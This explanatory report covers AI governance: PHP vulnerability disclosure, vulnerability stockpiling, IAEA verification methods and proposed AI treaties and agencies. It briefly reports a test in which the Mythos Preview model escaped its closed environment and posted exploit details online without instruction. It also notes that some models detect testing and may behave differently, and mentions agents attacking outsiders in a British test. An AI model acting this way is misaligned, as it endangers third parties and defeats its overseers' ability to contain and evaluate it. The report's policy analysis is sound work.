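One of the two flaws occurs when a request makes PHP run out of memory at a particular moment, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP can then leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as valid, which under certain conditions could let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

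Work on one flaw dragged on for months because decisions needed consensus and specialists were scarce (EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026)). Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, described a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Events then moved quickly:

- On 17 October, four days before any patch, someone tried to exploit the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded the attempt.
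- The flaws leaked a day before their planned disclosure, as Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported. The project brought its release forward to 13:40 UTC on 21 October.
- Mass attack activity began soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked.
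- By 30 October, Whittaker could write that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.
- In November the project patched seven more critical flaws. One of them existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Coordination would have helped most before anyone outside the project knew about the flaws, when a fix would have prevented the emergency. Governments whose hospitals and tax offices run on PHP could have paid for or lent a few full-time specialists. With defender access, the maintainers could also have retested the bugs they had shelved whenever a stronger model appeared.

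National response teams could also have warned operators a few days ahead, without giving technical details, that an important PHP update was coming and that they should list their servers and keep staff on duty. The release came at 9:40 a.m. in New York but 10:40 p.m. in Tokyo, when many offices were empty. If Amazon recognised the 17 October attempt as it happened, and not only later in its logs, a shared alert might have brought the release forward by several days.

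But every extra person who knows about a flaw can leak it, and this one leaked from people who already knew about it. That is a reason to tell most countries only the date of an update and to share the details only with those who write the fix and build the packages. Coordination would also have done little for the many servers that run outdated versions of PHP, and an even earlier release might have contained more incomplete fixes.

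### States that keep vulnerabilities for themselves

Intelligence agencies and militaries keep some vulnerabilities secret so that they can use them, and critics doubt that such states would help others find and fix them. Critics can cite the US National Security Agency, which kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years before someone stole and published its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, but that May other hackers used the tool in a worm that hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England.

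The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. China's 48-hour rule gives its government early access to flaws that companies report. Foreign governments have grounds to suspect the American testing framework too, because the NSA has a leading role in it and also breaks into foreign networks.

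Keeping a software flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover some 5.7% of a typical stockpile each year. At that rate, three-quarters would still be secret after five years. If AI raised the rate to 50% a year, only about 3% would be. A government that kept flaws secret would then be leaving its own banks and hospitals open to attack in exchange for weapons that would soon lose their value.

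But when flaws are easy to find, agencies can also easily replace the ones that expire, so they may keep smaller and newer stocks instead of giving them up. A regime can still work if it covers the flaws that companies and researchers report and excludes those the agencies find themselves. Governments could promise not to exploit a reported flaw before its patch is out, though other countries would rarely be able to tell whether they had kept the promise.

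### Tools that spread from defenders to attackers

The Microsoft and PHP leaks support the worry that sharing with defenders ends up helping attackers. The models can leak information too. Adrian and colleagues recount a test in which Mythos Preview escaped from its closed environment and, without being instructed to, posted details of an exploit on public websites. Anthropic said in June that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

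The risk that sharing will help attackers depends on what the defender receives. If a bank uses a model on the developer's servers, it never holds the weights, and the developer can monitor its requests and cut it off. An intruder who took over the bank's account could still do damage until somebody noticed, which is a reason for Anthropic's security requirements. The bank's list of unpatched flaws is harder to protect, because nobody can recall it once it leaks.

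Secrecy also works only briefly here. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. Shutting out foreign defenders therefore delays attackers by months at best, and the defenders lose that time for fixing their systems. This favours giving vetted defenders wide access, with tight limits on who sees unpatched flaws.

China is the difficult case, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other use its best hacking models. They could still share what those models find. American and Chinese banks both run Linux, so if a Chinese team reports a flaw in it to the maintainers, the patch protects American banks too.

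## How does the IAEA work, and which of its tools would carry over to AI?

Countries can patch shared software without inspecting one another, but if they agreed to limit what AI anyone may build, each would want proof that the others were complying. The IAEA has gathered that kind of proof for nuclear agreements since the early 1960s. Its inspectors can usually tell within months whether enough plutonium for a bomb has gone missing in a country that cooperates, but they cannot force a country to let them in.

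### From the Baruch Plan to the 1968 treaty

The first plan for controlling nuclear technology went much further than the IAEA does. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the UN that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all other nuclear activities, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and would not surrender its own veto. The plan stalled, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

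In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody turned it into weapons. The IAEA's founding Statute took effect in July 1957, but joining did not oblige a country to accept inspectors. For its first decade or so, the agency mostly inspected individual reactors and shipments whose owners or suppliers had agreed to inspections.

Most of the IAEA's current work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. In exchange, they got a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

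The treaty does not require the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to accept inspections. They later volunteered some of their sites. The IAEA says its only aim at selected facilities among them is to detect whether a state withdraws material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

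Inspection on today's scale began 24 years after Baruch's speech, and the most powerful countries could accept it partly because it applied mainly to other countries.

### What the inspectors do

A country that signs the standard agreement under the treaty first declares all its nuclear material and describes the design of every facility that will hold it. Inspectors use the designs to decide where to take measurements and put cameras. Under the current rule, a government must send the first design details as soon as it decides to build a facility. An older rule let it wait until 180 days before the material arrived.

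The operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse does, and inspectors compare the books with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 508 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, which the agency considers enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore need other evidence too.

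The IAEA uses seals and cameras to help track nuclear material between inspections. After counting the contents of a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and a camera watches the room. The next inspector can check the seal and the footage instead of measuring everything again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is broken, inspectors have to establish again what is there.

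During visits, some of them at short notice, inspectors measure a random sample. They have to expect tricks that, according to the IAEA, include dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. If a store held 100 containers, each with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, a government that wanted 25 kg would have to empty ten of them. Inspectors who opened 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The IAEA has counted 90% as a "high" probability of detection and 20% as "low", and it usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

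These checks show whether a declaration is correct, but it can still be incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Discoveries like this led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each country can choose to accept. A country that accepts it reports more of its activities, such as uranium mining, and lets inspectors into more places, usually with a day's notice. Inspectors can swab surfaces there and test for traces of uranium. Using this wider access, the IAEA visited three undeclared places in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA and 144 had an Additional Protocol.

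Each year the agency draws conclusions about individual states. The best result, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. Seventy-five states received it for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others with an Additional Protocol, the agency concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with little or no nuclear material, whose agreements follow an outdated text.

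That year the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per location. Inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency can manage with so few visits because nuclear material accounts, seals and cameras cover the time between them.

If a state won't explain a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its assistance or suspend the state's membership privileges.

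### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material matters and how quickly they must detect the loss. The IAEA's threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
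|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

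The detection goals apply in full where the agency has not drawn a broader conclusion; elsewhere inspectors can take longer. The goals roughly match the time a state would need to make the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The match is loose for the most dangerous materials. A well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into parts in about a week, while the detection goal is one month. Safeguards therefore also depend on deterrence, which requires a government to believe that others will find out soon and that it will regret the consequences.

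### Krawec's 24 tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, July 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" treat the agency as a whole. Krawec grouped the tools by where their information comes from: the state itself, inspectors in the field, or other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in AI model development and in compute, then asked how technically difficult it would be, whether it needed many countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it would take a year or decades.

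Three examples illustrate the range:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments in one searchable place | High | Needs nobody's consent |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish compute use, incidents and details of outside audits | Medium | Depends on developers' willingness |
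| Physical inventory list | Confidential list of the chips, servers and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low | Needs a body with the power to demand it |

An AI version of the IAEA's database would take fairly little work. The agency's software collects news, journal articles and social media posts twice a day and tags each one by country, facility and stage of nuclear production. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the entries. A research group could build the AI version without a treaty.

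The IAEA's tools for measuring radioactivity or nuclear material carry over least well to AI. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a swab years later, but a training run leaves no comparable residue in a data centre.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily someone could start using each tool, not how much it would catch. If the tools were ranked by how well they would catch a determined cheat, the order would probably be almost the reverse. A government hiding a training run would keep it out of the news and voluntary reports. An inventory would be harder to evade, because the government would have to falsify the list and inspectors could compare it with what is in the building.

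Krawec advises combining sources of information, as the IAEA does. If a company lists 50,000 chips at a site but shipping records show that 80,000 arrived, inspectors know to ask about the other 30,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agency's distinction between correct and complete declarations. For AI, a declaration would be correct if the listed chips were there and doing what their owner says, and complete if it included every data centre.

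### Who does the inspecting

States can also inspect each other without creating an agency. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) gives this example and compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

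In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an international body did the inspecting in 4.9%. In treaties with many members, an international body did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases. This is partly because two countries can easily arrange mutual visits, while 100 countries form 4,950 possible pairs. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The sample is small, though (the percentages fit 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in larger ones), and more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties had no neutral inspectorate. If the pattern holds for AI, a deal between only Washington and Beijing would probably use American and Chinese inspectors rather than an IAEA-style agency.

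International bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with site visits as a backup. But the gap may exist partly because international bodies often deal with nuclear material and nuclear explosions, which instruments detect well.

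The database also contains ten clauses that forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites and other sensors, and seven that ban concealment. All of them are in two-party treaties. Unless a global AI treaty had similar clauses, a country could hide a data centre from foreign satellites without breaking any rule.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better model than the IAEA in some respects. The convention it enforces took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for every member, so the United States and China have to accept inspectors on the same terms as everyone else. The OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors also visit private factories that make ordinary products from chemicals with possible military uses. These companies have trade secrets to protect, as AI developers do. But chemical inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would,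 because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" in another member state with as little as 12 hours' notice. No government is known to have used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected state.

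Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had opened no official investigation when Wasil wrote that November. Applying the same rules to great powers improves on the nuclear treaty, but it does not guarantee enforcement.

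### Counting chips and judging models

The comparison between nuclear material and AI works best for chips. Inspectors can count them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who supports the idea of an IAEA-style agency for AI, thinks this supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one (*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*).

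Accounting does not work for the models themselves, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas a plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium has 8 kg less. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A compute threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2031. The physics of a bomb does not change, but an equivalent decline would cut the significant quantity of plutonium from 8 kg to 250 g in five years. An AI agency would have to lower its threshold and inspect more and more sites, or keep it and cover only the newest capabilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspectors'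 procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Detection time is just as much of a problem. Inspectors who came every few weeks could catch a large training run in progress, because one takes months, but they would be far too slow to catch someone copying a model or removing its safeguards, which can take hours.

Judging what an AI model can do is harder than counting physical items. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that people who check AI capabilities must be as capable as those they inspect, which nuclear inspectors need not be. Some frontier models can also detect when they are being tested and might behave differently as a result, which a centrifuge cannot do. Hiring inspectors would be difficult too. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–$130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may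 earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that such differences are a reason to drop the comparison altogether. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, in which suppliers share materials with countries that follow the rules and withhold them from countries that want weapons. This works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium.

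Horowitz and Kahn see no such ingredient in AI. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce how many are needed. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, controlling the frontier achieves little. They add that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather work through standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they worry that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" would take effort away from more practical schemes.

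Later events support one part of this argument and weaken another. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on hacking tests within weeks, which suggests that capabilities spread too fast for a cartel. But Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that AI is "not a weapon at all", which is harder to defend now that Mythos can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. AI is still a general-purpose technology, but that is less reassuring than it was in June 2025.

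Their objection also applies more strongly to keeping AI away from countries than to checking what large developers do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that individual states and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, rather than the IAEA, apply nuclear export controls. Even if every country had plenty of chips, inspectors could in principle check a promise not to start training runs above a certain size, provided that such runs needed large sites and there were not too many of those sites. Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track a hundred of each.

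Governments can also borrow individual tools before deciding whether they want an agency. They could fund Krawec's public database now, and ask for confidential chip inventories later if they ever agree on a limit that requires them.

The bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would be harder to copy for AI. The IAEA still gives member states training and nuclear technology in exchange for meeting their obligations, and Krawec suggests looking for an AI equivalent. But a country that can download a good open-weight model for free has little reason to accept inspections to get one. Advanced chips would be a better offer, as long as only a few suppliers can make them.

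### Iran: finding a breach and stopping it

Supporters of the nuclear model point to the IAEA's record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency's monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment sites in the early 2000s. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers first, and says inspectors then followed up on their information. An AI inspectorate might also depend on insiders to tell it where to look.

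In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early design information, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. They could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure what came out. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% by June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but no other non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT has enriched uranium to that level.

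On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, after Iran had failed for years to adequately explain the traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

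So the agency had detected the problem, measured most of it and reported it. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, and that Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors were less able to determine whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, on which the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to judge intentions, for instance if a company had enough chips for a forbidden training run but had not started one.

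The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended the agency's continuity of knowledge. The agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but in November 2026, 17 months after the strikes, nobody outside Iran could say for certain where the 440.9 kg was. Inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged sites by February 2026, before a new war stopped their work again. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the agency did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant.

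On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Punishment was unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can both veto sanctions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", but the United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran's president offered to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

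After the 2006 referral, by contrast, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. With these limits, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it broke them. The United States left the deal in 2018. The IAEA monitored Iran throughout, but the effect of its findings depended on whether the major powers agreed.

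With AI, the warning time could be much shorter. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes might take only hours, though nobody knows yet. The most likely violators would also be harder to punish, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and either government could veto any Security Council action against itself. Other countries could still respond to an inspector's findings, for example by closing their markets to the developer, but they would have to be willing to bear the resulting losses themselves.

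## What kinds of agency or treaty have been proposed?

Most designs for an AI body are meant to avoid the IAEA's dependence on the Security Council to punish violations. Some tie membership to trade or the supply of chips, so that a country that breaks the rules would lose access to these without a Security Council vote. Others require so little of their members that punishment hardly matters.

Two surveys from 2023 sorted the options by what the body would do. Lewis Ho and colleagues described four: a panel to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor them, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that each has precedents among existing organisations. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature and found seven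 functions, including political negotiation and emergency response. The UN's panel and Dialogue already cover science and political discussion. For the other functions, the main designs make very different demands:

| Design | Who must join | What members give up | What they gain | Who decides | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A few large markets, ideally with the chip suppliers | The freedom to leave civilian AI unregulated | Trade with other members, under similar rules | A board with seats for frontier and other states | Lose trade in AI goods, perhaps also chips |
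| Inspectorate with chip controls | The United States and the allies that make chips | Chip sales to states that fail inspection | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | Not settled, but chip-making states have most of the leverage | Cannot buy advanced chips in bulk |
| Prohibition | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Larger models and much AI research | Assurance that rivals have stopped too | The United States and China, by consensus | Face a chip embargo, sanctions and possibly sabotage |
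| Shared research | Enough rich states to pay for it | Money, and sole control of the results | Facilities that few could afford alone | A council of members | Lose little if results are public, a lot if they are secret |
| Severity scale | Any two states | Secrecy about failures | Earlier and clearer warnings | Each state rates its own incidents | May miss warnings |

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to license large training runs (above a suggested 10²⁴ FLOP), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The country's own regulator would inspect the companies, and the organization would check that the necessary laws were in place and that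 the regulator enforced them.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to join. If a country let its laboratories train models without licences, and a carmaker there built one of those models into its driving software, certified countries would refuse the cars and might also stop selling the country chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major states could start the scheme and that these trade rules would draw in others. They model the scheme partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which rates countries' defences against money laundering and publishes lists of those with weak defences.

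Punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the punisher too, so each country hopes that others will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. They concede that the same rule could make the scheme collapse if a key market left, because the remaining members would have to stop trading with it or leave too. If the United States left, few countries would probably be willing to give up American software.

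The plan suits countries with secrets to protect, since no foreign inspectors enter their laboratories. But setting standards can also reveal secrets. If an American company learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the licensing threshold should fall, and explaining why would reveal to rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, though they admit this would persuade fewer people.

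They also cite evidence that treaties are most likely to achieve their aims when trade or finance laws back them up. This is harder to apply to AI than to cars, which have to pass through customs. A company in a certified country could download an open-weight model from an uncertified one and build it into a product without telling anyone. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

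### An inspectorate with control of chips

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions. Each country would start with rules of its own, under which companies notify the government of training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP and later submit a risk assessment or even seek approval. An International AI Agency would bring these rules into line, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would then forbid members to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. (The fourth institution, an allied project to train frontier models, is a form of shared research.)

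The chips agreement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. Belfield thinks it would be easier to run than the treaty. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them for long. A register of chip owners could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

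Smuggling is an obvious weakness of a chip ban. American prosecutors broke up a network in 2025 that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under a year, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for serious research but far fewer than the largest data centres hold. The bigger question is how much a ban would hurt a country that was learning to make its own chips.

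Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of rivalry, Chinese anger at the existing export controls, and fear of espionage. Its inspectors would then mostly visit countries that already trust one another. Belfield argues that the agreement would give China a way to regain access to the chips, while today's controls shut it out whatever it does. The agreement would be a better offer for China than the current controls, provided China still wants the chips and believes Washington would restore access.

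Other countries might resent the agreement for unfairly allowing some states a powerful technology and denying it to others, a complaint they already make about the nuclear treaty. Permission to buy chips is also worth little to a country that can't afford them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs. For most of the rest, the agency's help with skills and computing would matter more than the right to import chips.

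Belfield wanted the agency to grow out of the network of testing institutes, starting with evaluations of the GPT-5 generation of models in 2025. So far the institutes have mostly tested such models separately.

### Stopping larger models altogether

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt the development of more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the cost. Someone who puts the risk far lower will find the price much too high. Their draft sets four limits:

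- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- It bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that already exist.
- Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

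The last limit makes the first one hard to break in secret. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its theoretical speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so the lower limit depends much more on people obeying the law.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make general-purpose models more capable. Without such a ban, if efficiency kept tripling each year, the rate they cite, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check such a ban and guesses that making the research a crime would reduce it to 1–10% of its former level. People could still work on the banned ideas without a data centre.

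The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids the question of intent that troubled the inspectors in Iran, because nobody has to prove what a laboratory was planning.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would track chips and monitor their use. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits for 30 days without asking the council. The council could invite other countries to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

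This arrangement has a serious gap, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Any member can request a surprise inspection, and the host must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council approves by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. Those services might well discover a secret project, but the agreement would give them no right to enter it.

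Non-member states could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then turn to "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or air strikes. According to the proposal, the political will for these measures does not exist, so states should build up to them in stages, beginning with transparency.

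A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need a licence under Trager's plan, fall just below the threshold for extra scrutiny under Belfield's, and be illegal under Scher's.

### A CERN for AI

CERN has about two dozen member states, which pay according to their national income and have one vote each. European countries founded it because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any of them to build alone. Frontier AI may also be becoming too expensive for one country to develop. Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 could need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, at a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so an AI laboratory with a similar budget could not train frontier models.

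Trager and colleagues point out that some supporters of a joint international laboratory want it to build advanced AI, to reduce the pressure to race, while others want it to study only safety. A safety laboratory would need less money and have fewer secrets to guard. It could publish its results, as CERN does, so countries that didn't join would also benefit. But it would still need companies to let it study their best models.

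Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project to build frontier AI is "neither feasible nor desirable", because the technology has military uses and the risk of theft is high. Belfield instead proposes an American-led project with allies and companies, organised like the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got earlier access and more of the technology. Compared with a private or a purely national project, Belfield ranks this one best on five of seven qualities, including safety and peacefulness, but worst on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Beijing might well find a project pooling American and allied resources more threatening than a single company.

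A truly global project would avoid that problem. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that such a project could become powerful relative to any one of its members, which gives them a reason not to create it.

### A severity scale for incidents

A far more modest idea is a severity scale for AI incidents, modelled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Since 1990, countries have used that scale to rate nuclear events from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. An event's rating is the highest of its scores for harm to people, damage inside the plant, and failures of safety systems, which count even if nobody was hurt. On a similar AI scale, the Hugging Face breach might score low for harm but high for loss of control.

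Such a scale becomes more useful when it triggers a duty to warn. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification five months later. Under a similar convention for AI, governments might promise to report any incident at level 3 or above, which would give the US-China channel the threshold it lacks. But the warning should not wait for the rating, which can take weeks to settle. Japan first rated Fukushima a 4, raised it to 5 six days later, and raised it to 7 only after a month.

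People would first have to agree on what an incident is. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, while Finke cites a count of 370 in 2025 from another database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions, including one from the OECD that requires actual harm and one from the AI Incident Database that also covers near misses. The British test in which agents attacked outsiders caused no known harm, so of these two it would probably meet only the AI Incident Database's definition. A third definition covers only events that become public, which would exclude anything one government told another in confidence.

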